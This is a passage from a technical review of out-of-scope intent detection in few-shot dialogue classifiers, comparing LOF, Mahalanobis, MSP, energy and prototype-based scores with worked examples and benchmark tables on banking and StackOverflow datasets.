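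Their margin loss rescales the features and the class weights to length one, so each logit depends only on the cosine of the angle between them. It then subtracts 0.35 from the correct class's cosine and multiplies all the cosines by 30 before the softmax. Suppose an example has a cosine of 0.8 with its own class and 0.6 with the only other class. The margin lowers the gap between the logits from 6 to −4.5 and raises the loss from 0.002 to 4.5, so training keeps pulling the example towards its class.

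They tested the method on SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant commands with seven intents from different domains, and on ATIS, a set of flight enquiries with 18 intents. The table gives F1 (%) on unseen intents, averaged over ten runs, with 25%, 50% or 75% of the classes known. DOC is a classifier with a separate yes-or-no output and threshold for each class.

| Dataset and known-class share | MSP, threshold 0.5 | DOC | LOF, ordinary loss | LOF, margin loss |
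|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS, 25% | 0.0 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| SNIPS, 50% | 6.2 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 84.1 |
| SNIPS, 75% | 8.3 | 63.9 | 65.8 | 78.8 |
| ATIS, 25% | 8.1 | 61.6 | 67.3 | 69.6 |
| ATIS, 50% | 15.3 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| ATIS, 75% | 17.2 | 37.7 | 38.9 | 39.6 |

The MSP column is a poor basis for comparison. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, explain that the known classes in this set-up together cover at least the stated share of the training sentences. SNIPS classes are about equal in size, so the 25% setting has two known classes. The larger of two probabilities is never below 0.5, so the MSP rule could not reject anything and its F1 had to be zero.

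DOC is a fairer comparison. With the ordinary loss, LOF beat it by 1.5 to 3.5 points on SNIPS, and the margin loss added another 3 to 15 points. On ATIS, the margin loss added at most 2.3 points, and every method except MSP did much worse when 75% of the intents were seen in training. Lin and Xu attribute this fall to overlap between the intents, which all concern air travel. Part of the fall may come from the measure, because F1 on unseen inputs tends to drop when fewer test queries are unseen.

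These experiments removed the unseen classes from training but kept every example of the known ones. SNIPS has 13,084 training sentences, or about 1,870 per intent. ATIS has 4,978, an average of 277 per intent, though its classes vary widely in size. Queries therefore had many potential neighbours, so the results are weak evidence of how the score performs when a class has only five examples. Wang and colleagues similarly criticise earlier work on rejecting queries for generally assuming plenty of labelled data.

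### Rankings on larger benchmarks

*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) includes two LOF-based methods in its comparison. One is Lin and Xu's margin loss, now with BERT as the encoder. The other is KNN-contrastive learning, which trains the features for neighbour-based scoring. The table shows how they rank among eight methods by F1 on unseen inputs when 25%, 50% and 75% of the classes are known.

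| Dataset | Margin loss and LOF | KNN-contrastive learning and LOF |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 5th, 5th, 5th | 2nd, 4th, 6th |
| BANKING77 | 5th, 5th, 7th | 4th, 6th, 6th |
| StackOverflow | 5th, 6th, 7th | 7th, 8th, 8th |

The new method in the paper ranked first in all nine settings. It draws boundaries around two small clusters per intent, but its developers used some out-of-scope queries to set the boundaries' width. The margin-loss figures match those in *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022) to two decimal places, so they come from BERT experiments of that time, and the comparison is older than its date suggests.

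The 2022 paper also includes LOF on ordinary BERT features. With 25% of classes known, its accuracy on CLINC150 was 87.8%, the third best of eleven methods. On StackOverflow it was 25.0%, below even MSP's 27.9%. Five of the 20 StackOverflow classes were known, so a system that accepted every question and labelled all the known ones correctly would also reach 25%. LOF was presumably accepting almost everything. This suggests a badly placed threshold, though the ranking may also have been poor, which accuracy does not measure. A shortage of examples does not explain the low accuracy, because the training set had 600 questions per class.

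The benefit of the margin loss is less certain with BERT. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) paired LOF with each loss in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*. On CLINC150 at the 25% share, accuracy was 76.5% with the ordinary loss and 68.6% with the margin loss. On StackOverflow at the 75% share, it was 77.4% with the ordinary loss and 80.0% with the margin loss.

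Zhan and colleagues argue that methods such as LOF often do badly with too little training data. Results on their smallest dataset, COVID-19 questions with about 79 training sentences per intent, give this some support. At the 25% share, LOF's accuracy was 42.0% with the ordinary loss, and MSP's was 52.1%. But LOF had the higher macro F1, and the dataset differs from the others in more than size.

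### Removing one example

The class on the line shows the effect of a small sample more directly. If the developer had not written the example at 9, the nearest neighbours of the query at 10.5 would be 8 and 7. The example at 8 would have neighbours at 7 and 6, with reachability distances of 1 and 2. The example at 7 would have neighbours at 6 and 8, also with reachability distances of 1 and 2. Its distance to 8 would be 2 because 8 would be at the edge of the class and have a k-distance of 2.

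| Step, with k = 2 | Examples at 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Examples at 5, 6, 7, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Query's nearest neighbours | 9 and 8 | 8 and 7 |
| Distances from the query | 1.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| k-distances of the neighbours | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Reachability distances | 2 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| Query's average | 2.25 | 3 |
| Query's density | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Density of each neighbour | 0.67 | 0.67 |
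| LOF | 1.5 | 2.0 |

With a threshold of 1.8, the system accepts the query in the first case and rejects it in the second, although the query and the class are the same. The decision depends on whether the developer wrote one more sentence.

The score is less sensitive to the removal of one example when the sample is larger. If the class had 41 examples, spaced 0.1 apart from 5 to 9, the query would score 10.3, and removing the example at 9 would raise this to 11.0. The score changes by 6% rather than 33%, and both values are far above any likely threshold. With five examples the same query scores only 1.5, so a threshold that suits one sample size may not suit another if k stays the same.

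### When k exceeds the size of a class

Breunig and colleagues give two guidelines for the smallest k to use. First, k should be at least 10, because smaller values let chance variation into the scores. With k below 10, some points drawn from a uniform distribution can score well above 1, even though that distribution has no outliers. Second, a cluster should contain at least k points, or LOF cannot identify a nearby point as an outlier relative to that cluster. Wang and colleagues tested LOF with as few as five training examples per class, and at that size no value of k satisfies both guidelines.

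If k is too large for a class, the score uses neighbours from other classes. Suppose a second class has examples at 26, 27, 28, 29 and 30, and k is 5. Each example has only four classmates, so its fifth neighbour belongs to the other class. The k-distances, which ranged from 1 to 2, now range from 17 to 21, and every training example has an average reachability distance of 19. The query at 10.5 also has an average of 19, so it scores exactly 1.0. A query at 16, in the empty space between the classes, scored 5.0 with k = 2 but now scores 0.96, so LOF no longer identifies points in the gap as outliers.

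Breunig and colleagues measured a related effect in synthetic two-dimensional data with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points. For k between 10 and 35, all the points in the smallest cluster looked like strong outliers, while scores in the largest cluster stayed close to 1. A bank could have this problem if it added an intent with five examples to an assistant that has hundreds for each of the others. Genuine requests for the new intent would get high outlier scores. Applying the result to text is an inference, as is the example with two small classes.

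Default settings make the problem easy to run into. scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection* relates k to cluster size, but notes that the information needed to set it this way is usually unavailable and recommends 20, which generally works. The bank's assistant has 20 training queries, five for each of its four intents. With k at 20, every query's neighbourhood is practically the entire training set, so the score is no longer local.

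Larger samples of text do not seem to cause this problem. Zhou, Liu and Qiu (2022), in *KNN-Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Domain Intent Classification*, tested LOF on CLINC150 with 100 training queries per intent and with 50. On features from a standard contrastive method, F1 on out-of-scope queries was 70.1% with 100 and 70.3% with 50. On features from their own method, it was 76.4% and 75.7%. Even 50 queries per intent is far more than the 10 to 20 neighbours that Breunig and colleagues found sufficient for most datasets, so these results do not show how LOF performs with five or ten queries per intent.

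### High dimensions and crowded regions

The number of features is another likely cause, though this argument is theoretical. If the 768 numbers in a BERT feature vector were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, the distance between two random sentences of the same class would average about 39, with a standard deviation of only about 1. Suppose the centre of an unseen class were ten standard deviations from that of the known class. With a single feature, the two classes would hardly ever overlap. With 768, the average distance between sentences of different classes would be about 40.4, only 3% more than within a class. LOF would be roughly 1.03, so a threshold of 1.5 would accept nearly every query from the unseen class.

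Real features are less extreme because they are correlated and training concentrates the differences between classes in relatively few directions. Breunig and colleagues briefly tried LOF on 64-dimensional colour data from television images and found plausible outliers with scores of up to 7. A large number of dimensions alone therefore does not make LOF fail. With only a few examples, though, the model has less data from which to learn the useful directions.

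LOF also cannot reject an unseen class that falls inside a known one. On the line, a query at 7.4 scores 0.83 whatever the customer meant by it. This follows from the definition, and the proof about points deep inside a cluster covers the general case. How often unseen classes fall there has to be measured, but Lin and Xu's poor results on ATIS are consistent with this being common when all the intents come from one domain. More training examples would not help, because they would make the region denser.

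### Smaller k, pooled classes and neighbourhood training

Reducing k keeps the neighbours within one class but makes the score less stable. The table shows the query at 10.5 again, with and without the example at 9.

| k | With the example at 9 | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

At k = 1, losing one example raises the score by two thirds, from 1.5 to 2.5. At k = 3 the score is steadier but closer to 1, the typical score for members of the class. Breunig and colleagues suggest computing LOF for a range of k and taking the maximum, but in this small class the maximum is the k = 1 score, so it is equally unstable.

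Pooling the classes into one group allows a larger k, but the score then no longer reflects the gaps between classes. With the two classes on the line and k = 5, LOF accepts the query at 16 but gives a score of 1.7 to a query at 60, which is 30 units from the nearest example. A pooled score might reject the question about an extended zip code and still accept a banking question that falls between two known intents.

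Another way to pool the examples is to subtract each class's mean from its examples, so that all classes share one centre. Nineteen intents with five examples each would then provide 95 points around that centre, enough for a k of 10 or 20. But this assumes that all classes have about the same spread, so it loses LOF's main advantage, adapting to tight and loose classes. Five examples also give only a rough estimate of each mean.

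KNN-contrastive learning changes the features instead. Standard contrastive training pulls together all the examples of a class and pushes different classes apart. Zhou and colleagues object that this can close gaps inside a class where unseen inputs lie. Their loss pulls each example only towards its nearest neighbours within the class and pushes it away from examples of other classes. They add this loss to cross-entropy and then score inputs with LOF, which makes no assumption about the shape of a class. As a result of the new loss, one class in CLINC150 split into two or three clusters.

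| Dataset and known-class share | Standard contrastive training and LOF | KNN-contrastive learning and LOF |
|---|---|---|
| BANKING77, 25% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| BANKING77, 75% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| StackOverflow, 25% | 84.5% | 92.7% |
| StackOverflow, 75% | 71.7% | 74.2% |

The figures are F1 on unseen inputs, again with full training sets. Performance rose and then fell as the number of neighbours in the loss increased from 20 to about 80. This fits the idea that pulling too many examples together closes useful gaps, but the differences were only around one point.

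On StackOverflow at the 25% share, Zhou and colleagues report 92.7%, but the same method scored 15.3% in the 2026 comparison. Its overall accuracy there was 28.7%, which implies that it accepted roughly nine in ten unseen-class questions. The threshold is a plausible cause. Zhou and colleagues chose theirs by performance on known classes in the validation set, and they acknowledge that nobody can set it accurately without examples from unseen classes.

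With five examples per class, the method would also reduce to the standard contrastive training it was meant to improve on. It is designed to pull each example towards its 20 nearest neighbours in the same class, but each class would have only four other examples, so it would pull towards all of them. The training procedure also keeps a queue of at least 6,500 recent feature vectors to provide enough examples of other classes. With 95 training sentences, that queue would contain each sentence almost 70 times.

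## Five, ten and twenty examples per class: four scores on banking and programming questions

Wang and colleagues tested LOF with fewer examples per class than its guidelines allow, and compared it with MSP, the energy score and the Mahalanobis score. All four used features or logits from a BERT model trained with cross-entropy on 5, 10 or 20 examples of each known class. In the main experiment, 25% of the classes were known (19 of the 77 banking intents and five of the 20 StackOverflow topics). The results are averages over three random runs.

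*Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (2025) shows part of a list of 19 banking intents and a customer's question about an exchange fee. The list includes "exchange rate" and "exchange via app", so the classifier has to judge whether the question is close enough to either intent.

Wang and colleagues set the threshold to accept 75% of the known-class queries in the validation set. They describe this rule only for their own method, but most of their figures for the other scores are consistent with it.

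### Results at each sample size

The table gives F1 (%) on unseen inputs.

| Score | BANKING77, 5 shots | 10 | 20 | StackOverflow, 5 shots | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 36.2 | 59.9 | – | 30.3 | 32.3 | 87.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.1 | 67.6 | 82.0 | 36.9 | 42.7 | 65.1 |
| MSP | 67.7 | 72.7 | – | 48.4 | 52.5 | 66.8 |
| Energy | 71.0 | 77.2 | 85.1 | 49.5 | 55.6 | 71.5 |

Two cells are empty because the published LOF and MSP rows for BANKING77 at 20 shots are identical on all six measures. One row is probably a copy of the other, so neither is usable. The paper appears to contain a similar mistake in a table captioned as banking, where a row for its own method repeats a StackOverflow result.

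With five examples per class, the two scores that model feature density did worst on both datasets. On BANKING77 they were at least 25 points behind MSP. UniNL, an earlier method that scores an input by its distance to nearby training examples, was between MSP and the density scores at 53.0%.

F1 is an awkward measure here because about three quarters of the test queries come from unseen classes. A system that rejected every banking query would have an F1 of 85.9%, higher than any of the four scores reached at any sample size.

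Recall and F1 together show how many known-class queries each score rejected. At five shots on BANKING77, the Mahalanobis score rejected 29.2% of the 2,320 unseen-class queries, or about 677. Its F1 of 42.1% implies a precision of about 75%, so it rejected about 898 queries in total. The other 221 were 29% of the 760 known-class queries. The middle column below gives the result of this calculation for each score, which is approximate because the published figures are averages over runs.

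| Score, BANKING77 at 5 shots | Unseen queries rejected | Known queries rejected | Known queries accepted with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 23% | 19% | 53% |
| Mahalanobis | 29% | 29% | 47% |
| MSP | 56% | 31% | 54% |
| Energy | 60% | 29% | 54% |

The Mahalanobis score was therefore no better than chance at this threshold, since rejecting 29% of the queries at random would have produced the same F1. LOF was only slightly better. MSP and energy rejected about twice as many unseen queries as the Mahalanobis score while wrongly rejecting nearly the same number of known ones, so their advantage comes from better ranking, not a stricter threshold.

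MSP and energy also rejected more of the classifier's mistakes. About three quarters of the known-class queries they accepted had the right label, compared with two thirds for LOF and Mahalanobis.

None of these error rates would be acceptable to a bank. The energy score accepted about 48% of all queries, and 72% of those answers were wrong. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because so many queries came from unseen classes that even a perfect system would get 48% of its answers wrong if it accepted the same share of queries. The Mahalanobis score accepted 71% of the queries, and 84% of those answers were wrong.

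### LOF's reversal on StackOverflow

LOF's F1 on StackOverflow rose from 32.3% at 10 shots to 87.5% at 20, 16 points above the next best of the four scores. But it had gone from accepting most inputs to rejecting most of them, so its recall on unseen questions rose from 20.7% to 96.9% while its accuracy on known classes fell from 54.5% to 26.1%.

At 10 shots, LOF rejected about 21% of unseen questions and 22% of known ones, again no better than chance. At 20 shots, it rejected 97% of unseen questions and 74% of known ones, while coverage fell from 79% to 9% and risk from 83% to 27%. Rejecting every question would have given an F1 of 85.7%, and LOF's apparently excellent F1 at 20 shots is less than two points higher.

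A threshold that accepts 75% of known-class validation questions should not reject 74% of known-class test questions. The small validation set can't explain this, because with 50 questions, the number at 10 shots, chance would usually move the rejection rate by no more than about 12 points from the intended 25%. The sign may have been reversed for LOF. If 75% of known-class scores were above the LOF cut-off, as they are for MSP, rejecting high LOF values would reject about 75% of known questions. This is a guess, and the number of neighbours, which Wang and colleagues do not report, could also have contributed.

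### Measurements and explanations

Wang and colleagues say that LOF fails because outliers easily disturb it, the Mahalanobis score because a few examples give a poor covariance estimate, and MSP and energy because overfitting makes them overconfident. They also plot the scores of known and unseen inputs, which overlap heavily for Mahalanobis, MSP and energy. The plots confirm that the scores rank inputs badly but don't identify the cause. The experiments did not vary LOF's neighbourhood size, the covariance estimate or the size of the logits while holding the rest fixed.

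Some unseen queries must have received higher MSP scores than known ones. Overconfidence alone would not explain MSP's poor results, because it would also raise the scores of the validation queries and therefore the threshold.

With a fixed threshold, MSP can fail in the opposite direction. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection*, gave a BERT classifier six examples for each of 19 banking intents and rejected inputs with an MSP below 0.5. The average F1 over the known classes was only 14.4%, compared with 33.6% for LOF with the ordinary loss and 37.2% for LOF with the margin loss. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, MSP scored higher than LOF on this measure with five examples per class, 36.4% to 27.1%.

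The likely explanation is that the classifier spread its probability over 19 intents and seldom gave any of them more than half, so the system rejected most genuine requests. With 12 examples per intent, MSP's figure rose to 42.0%. Zhan and colleagues therefore see excessive rejection of known classes as the main few-shot problem, while Wang and colleagues emphasise wrongly accepted unseen inputs. Both can be right about their own systems, because which error is more common depends largely on the threshold.

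### Why 95 vectors are too few for the Mahalanobis score

The covariance explanation has better evidence behind it, though most of it comes from other experiments. The Mahalanobis score treats each known class as a Gaussian cloud of feature vectors, and assumes that the clouds have different centres but the same shape. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed it as a confidence score for neural classifiers. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, applied it to dialogue systems with thousands of training examples, where it beat MSP. The score is a squared distance:

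score(x) = min over known classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Here z is the input's feature vector and μ_c is the mean of the training vectors in class c. The covariance matrix Σ is the average of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ over all training examples, where c is each example's class.

Along a suitable set of perpendicular directions, the distance to one class becomes a simple sum:

y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_d²/λ_d,

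where yᵢ is how far the input lies from the class mean in direction i, and λᵢ is the variance of the training features in that direction. Directions with a small variance get the largest weights, as *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) points out. A deviation of 2 where the variance is 4 adds 1 to the score, but a deviation of only 0.2 where the variance is 0.01 adds 4.

These low-variance directions can be more useful than the high-variance ones for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, split the 512 directions of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 into the nine with the most variance and the remaining 503. Classification accuracy was 94.1% with the top nine and 20.5% with the rest. But the rest were better for detecting photographs of house numbers, with an AUROC of 94.1%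 compared with 88.1% for the top nine. The Mahalanobis score therefore depends on accurate estimates of many small variances.

Five examples of each of 19 intents are too few to estimate an invertible covariance matrix Σ over BERT's 768 dimensions. The deviations of five vectors from their mean sum to zero, so each class contributes at most four independent directions, for a total of at most 76. The estimated variance is zero in at least 692 directions, which makes Σ singular. Even 20 examples per intent cover at most 361 directions. On StackOverflow, with five known classes, the maximum is 20 directions at 5 shots and 95 at 20 shots.

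Software often uses a pseudo-inverse instead, which gives zero weight to every direction with no estimated variance. Suppose a class has two training examples, at (1, 0) and (3, 0). The mean is (2, 0), and the variances are 1 and 0. A query at (2, 5) is far from both examples, but it differs from the mean only in the second direction, so it gets a score of 0, the best possible score for membership in the class.

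Shrinkage avoids this by mixing the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix:

(1 − α)Σ + α · (average variance) · I.

With α = 0.1, the variances in the example become 0.95 and 0.05, and the query's score rises from 0 to 500. The small added variance is an assumption about directions in which the data contains no information, but it makes the matrix invertible.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, tested the covariance explanation. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on five examples for each of 12 intents in a dialogue dataset called ROSTD. They then kept the network fixed and varied the number of vectors used to estimate the covariance. Increasing that number from the 60 training vectors to about 30,000 raised the AUROC from 85.0% to 98.9%, close to the 99.8% that Podolskiy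 and colleagues had obtained by training on the full dataset. The features from five-shot training therefore still separated known from unseen inputs, but the score needed a better covariance estimate to reflect that separation.

Most of the improvement had occurred by 400 vectors, when a 768-dimensional covariance is still singular, so the lack of an exact inverse cannot be the whole problem. It must also matter how many directions the sample covers and how accurately it estimates their variances.

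Talur and colleagues also compared the standard covariance estimate with a shrinkage estimate on four datasets, computing both from only the five or ten examples per class. The last four columns give AUROC (%) with five examples per class.

| Dataset | Training vectors | Mahalanobis, standard | Mahalanobis, shrinkage | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, merged into 3 intents | 15 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
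| SNIPS, 5 known intents | 25 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 60 | 85.1 | 94.4 | 92.1 | 93.9 |
| CLINC150, 150 intents | 750 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 94.1 | 95.0 |

Every class has five examples, but the standard score improves steadily down the table as the total number of vectors grows, because all classes share one covariance matrix. Shrinkage recovers most of the lost performance, but mainly brings the score level with MSP and energy. With shrinkage, the score beats energy by at most 1.5 points, which is less than the variation of about three points between training samples on the three smaller sets.

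Wang and colleagues do not mention using shrinkage, so their near-chance result at five shots may be due more to the estimator than to Gaussian scores in general. It is unknown whether shrinkage would have helped as much on their banking queries.

Another remedy, used in *ReMaD* (2026), is to drop the directions with the least variance so that the score doesn't magnify noise. But Kamoi and Kobayashi's results suggest that these directions may include the ones that best distinguish unseen inputs. With only 95 vectors, though, it may be impossible to tell the useful small variances from noise.

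Sample size has a similar effect in image classification. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared scores on 16 pairs of known and unseen image datasets. The Mahalanobis score beat MSP on 14 pairs with full training sets but on only seven with a tenth of the data. They also attribute the drop to the covariance estimate.

### A prototype for each class

Wang and colleagues' own score avoids both the covariance matrix and the nearest neighbours. Their network projects each sentence's features to a vector s of 256 numbers and learns one vector of the same length, a prototype, for each known class. The score is the cosine similarity to the closest prototype:

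score(x) = max over known classes c of cos(s, p_c),

and a low value is a reason to reject.

Training combines two losses. The first pulls together examples of the same class and pushes different classes apart. The second pulls each example towards its class's prototype and away from the others, so the prototype settles near the centre of the class. Five examples can give a rough estimate of that centre, but they contain very little information about the shape of a class in hundreds of dimensions.

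The table shows F1 (%) on unseen inputs for the prototype score alone, and for a version that also trains on unlabelled text.

| Method | BANKING77, 5 shots | 10 | 20 | StackOverflow, 5 shots | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype score | 79.8 | 83.1 | 87.1 | 51.7 | 58.5 | 71.8 |
| Prototype score and unlabelled text | 82.5 | 89.5 | 90.3 | 70.8 | 84.2 | 90.6 |

On BANKING77, the prototype score beat energy by 8.9 points at five shots, 5.9 at ten and 2.0 at twenty. Wang and colleagues conclude that the advantage grows as examples become scarcer. The StackOverflow results support this less clearly, with leads of 2.2, 2.8 and 0.3 points. Even on five-shot BANKING77, the prototype score's 79.8% is below the 85.9% for rejecting every query, though it accepted and correctly labelled more known-class queries than energy did (61% against 54%).

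The methods compared differ in training as well as in score, because the four older scores used a network trained with cross-entropy. A result at 10 shots on BANKING77 partly separates the two effects. When Wang and colleagues trained the network with a contrastive loss, which also pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, the Mahalanobis score's F1 rose from 67.6% to 79.0%. This is above energy's 77.2% with ordinary training and four points below the prototype method. Most of the gap between the Mahalanobis and prototype methods at this sample size therefore came from the training.

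*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) reports a similar result for recognizing applications from encrypted network traffic. On the same features, a prototype score had an AUROC of 92.9% and the Mahalanobis score 93.5%, a difference within the variation between runs. Both did better than MSP. The features were probably learned from far more than five examples per class, so the result is more relevant to the choice between the two distance scores than to the few-shot case.

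### What the unlabelled text adds

The full method, APP, also uses the rest of the original training set without its labels. At 10 shots on BANKING77, this adds 8,813 queries, of which 6,721 belong to unseen classes. The network first trains on the labelled examples and then scores the unlabelled ones. It uses the fifth-highest and fifth-lowest scores as cut-offs, treats queries above the upper one as known and those below the lower one as unseen, and ignores the rest. Further training pulls the supposedly known queries towards the prototypes and pushes the supposedly unseen ones away. The process repeats for 50 rounds.

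The gain was 3 to 6 points on BANKING77 and 19 to 26 on StackOverflow. On StackOverflow with 10 examples per class, recall on unseen questions rose from 44.6% to 79.7%, while accuracy on known classes fell only from 63.2% to 61.7%. The extra text therefore improved the ranking and did not just make the system reject more questions.

Using only the supposedly known queries reduced five-shot F1 from 79.8% to 73.0% on BANKING77 and from 51.7% to 47.6% on StackOverflow, compared with using no unlabelled text. A classifier that mistakes unseen queries for known ones will train on its own mistakes. The details of the remedy are hard to reconstruct because the published margins for the two additional losses are 2.8 and 1.1, and a cosine cannot exceed 1.

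The unlabelled text contains examples of the same unseen classes that appear in the test set. This gives APP evidence about unseen inputs that a classifier trained only on known classes lacks, so APP has an easier task than the four scores. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) defends this kind of training by arguing that any deployed system can collect such a mixture for free. A bank could use its chat logs, for example. Talur and colleagues object that a team building a new assistant has no logs yet and is likely to have only five examples per intent at that stage.

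### More known classes

Wang and colleagues varied the share of known classes only with 10 examples per class, and only for the energy score and their own two methods. The table gives results with 25%, 50% and 75% of the classes known.

| Dataset and method | Recall on unseen inputs (%) | F1 on unseen inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BANKING77, energy | 68.8, 60.5, 55.0 | 77.2, 65.4, 49.2 |
| BANKING77, prototype | 78.0, 64.2, 62.5 | 83.1, 69.1, 53.2 |
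| BANKING77, APP | 87.0, 75.7, 65.7 | 89.5, 75.5, 54.1 |
| StackOverflow, energy | 41.8, 45.0, 42.8 | 55.6, 52.5, 39.2 |
| StackOverflow, prototype | 44.6, 54.1, 54.3 | 58.5, 59.7, 48.1 |
| StackOverflow, APP | 79.7, 80.2, 94.1 | 84.2, 77.7, 70.4 |

The fall in F1 is partly an artefact of the growing proportion of known questions. On StackOverflow, the energy score rejected about 42% of unseen questions and 25% of known ones when 25% of the classes were known, and almost exactly the same proportions when 75% were known. Its F1 still fell by 16 points, because known questions then outnumbered unseen ones by three to one and made up most of the rejections.

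On BANKING77, recall itself fell. The energy score also rejected fewer known queries at the 75% share, about 22% compared with 29%, so a more lenient threshold explains some of the drop. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to unseen queries that resemble a known intent. Such resemblance is more likely when there are more known intents. Talur and colleagues measured this effect on CLINC150, where increasing the number of known intents from 3 to 20 reduced the distance from an unseen query to the nearest class mean by 20%.

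Additional classes also help the standard Mahalanobis score, since each one adds vectors for estimating the shared covariance. With few intents and ten examples of each, Talur and colleagues found a wide gap between the standard and shrinkage estimates. With all 150 intents, and therefore 1,500 vectors, both versions had an AUROC of 96.1%.

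## Unseen classes from the same domain as the known ones

Wang and colleagues blame some missed rejections on unseen intents that resemble known ones, but they did not vary the resemblance directly. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues varied it in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) by testing few-shot classifiers on unseen classes both near to and far from the known ones.

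### Near and far test sets

The far queries are CLINC150's purpose-made out-of-scope queries, such as the one about an extended zip code. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of them and found that only four related to banking and none to credit cards. A banking classifier can therefore do well on them even if it fails to reject banking queries that belong to none of its known classes.

To get queries close to the known classes, they held out intents from the same domain. CLINC150 has 15 banking intents and 15 credit-card intents, and they removed five from each set that resemble some of the remaining ten. They also removed 27 of the 77 intents in BANKING77 at random. The table shows some similar intents that were split between the known and held-out sets.

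| Source | Known intent | Unseen intent |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, banking | bill balance | bill due |
| CLINC150, banking | account blocked | freeze account |
| CLINC150, credit cards | credit score | improve credit score |
| CLINC150, credit cards | redeem rewards | rewards balance |
| BANKING77 | exchange via app | exchange rate |

One CLINC150 query for "bill due" is "i would like to know when the bill is due", and one for "bill balance" is "i need to know the amounts due for my utilities and cable bills". Both customers ask about money they owe and use the word "due", but the first wants a date and the second an amount.

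Zhang and colleagues trained five pretrained encoders, including BERT and RoBERTa, on five or ten examples per known class and rejected queries with a low maximum softmax probability (MSP). They chose the threshold that maximised the sum of percentage accuracy on known-class queries, counting rejections as errors, and percentage recall on unseen-class queries. A system that rejects every query gets a sum of 100, from 0% accuracy and 100% recall.

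This threshold was tuned separately for near and far queries, on development data that included queries from the same held-out intents as the test set. A developer would not have such queries, so the results are probably better than a developer would get. The table shows the results for RoBERTa, generally the best of the five encoders.

| Known classes | Shots | Near: known accuracy | Near: unseen recall | Far: known accuracy | Far: unseen recall |
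|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 banking (10) | 5 | 83.8% | 78.4% | 83.8% | 97.0% |
| CLINC150 banking (10) | 10 | 76.6% | 86.4% | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| CLINC150 credit cards (10) | 5 | 64.5% | 86.8% | 81.2% | 96.7% |
| CLINC150 credit cards (10) | 10 | 81.0% | 83.9% | 87.5% | 94.6% |
| BANKING77 (50) | 5 | 43.0% | 83.1% | 62.1% | 93.9% |
| BANKING77 (50) | 10 | 59.7% | 79.1% | 70.3% | 94.0% |

The sum of accuracy and recall is 17 to 30 points lower for near queries than for far ones in every row. The first row is the best comparison because the known-class accuracies are identical, which suggests the thresholds were probably the same. The classifier there accepted 21.6% of near queries and 3.0% of far ones. Across all five encoders, the known-class accuracies match in 11 of the 30 comparisons, and in those 11 recall was 8 to 19 points lower for near queries.

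On BANKING77, tuning the threshold for near (same-domain) queries does harm mostly by making the classifier reject more queries from known classes. The published precision implies that the five-shot classifier rejected about 52% of known-class queries at that threshold, compared with about 21% at the threshold tuned for far (out-of-domain) queries.

Zhang and colleagues also emphasise the lower precision on near queries, but on CLINC150 the comparison is unfair because each domain's test set has 350 near queries and 1,000 far ones. In the first row of the table, precision was 78.6% for near queries and 92.9% for far ones. With only 350 far queries, precision on them would have been about 82%, so most of the difference comes from set size.

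Doubling the examples did not remove the gap. On BANKING77 the difference between the near and far sums fell from 30 points to 26, and on the CLINC150 banking intents it rose from 19 to 22. With the full training set of 50 queries per intent, RoBERTa was more confident on near queries than with five per intent, and still confused them with particular known intents. A shortage of examples therefore worsens the problem, especially on BANKING77, but doesn't cause it.

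The gap also appears with a larger language model. *IDALC* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned Llama 2 was 84.0% accurate when the unseen intents resembled known ones, and 97.1% when they resembled neither the known intents nor each other. But the gap is not inevitable, since one version of the system the paper proposes scored 96.3% and 95.3%, respectively.

### Features that the known classes never needed

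The likely cause is that a classifier only has to learn what distinguishes its known classes. Two of the ten known banking intents in CLINC150, "bill balance" and "pay bill", concern bills. To identify them, the classifier must recognise that a query is about a bill and whether the customer wants to pay it or get information. No known intent covers a bill's due date, so the classifier can fit its training data without separating dates from amounts. A question about when a bill is due concerns a bill and asks for information, the same features that identify "bill balance".

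Two queries with the same feature vector z have the same LOF and Mahalanobis scores. They also have the same logits, since v = Wz + b, and therefore the same MSP and energy scores. If the feature vectors of an unseen class have the same distribution as those of a known class, each of these scores has an AUROC of 50% for telling the two classes apart. A better threshold, a better density estimate or more examples of "bill balance" would not help.

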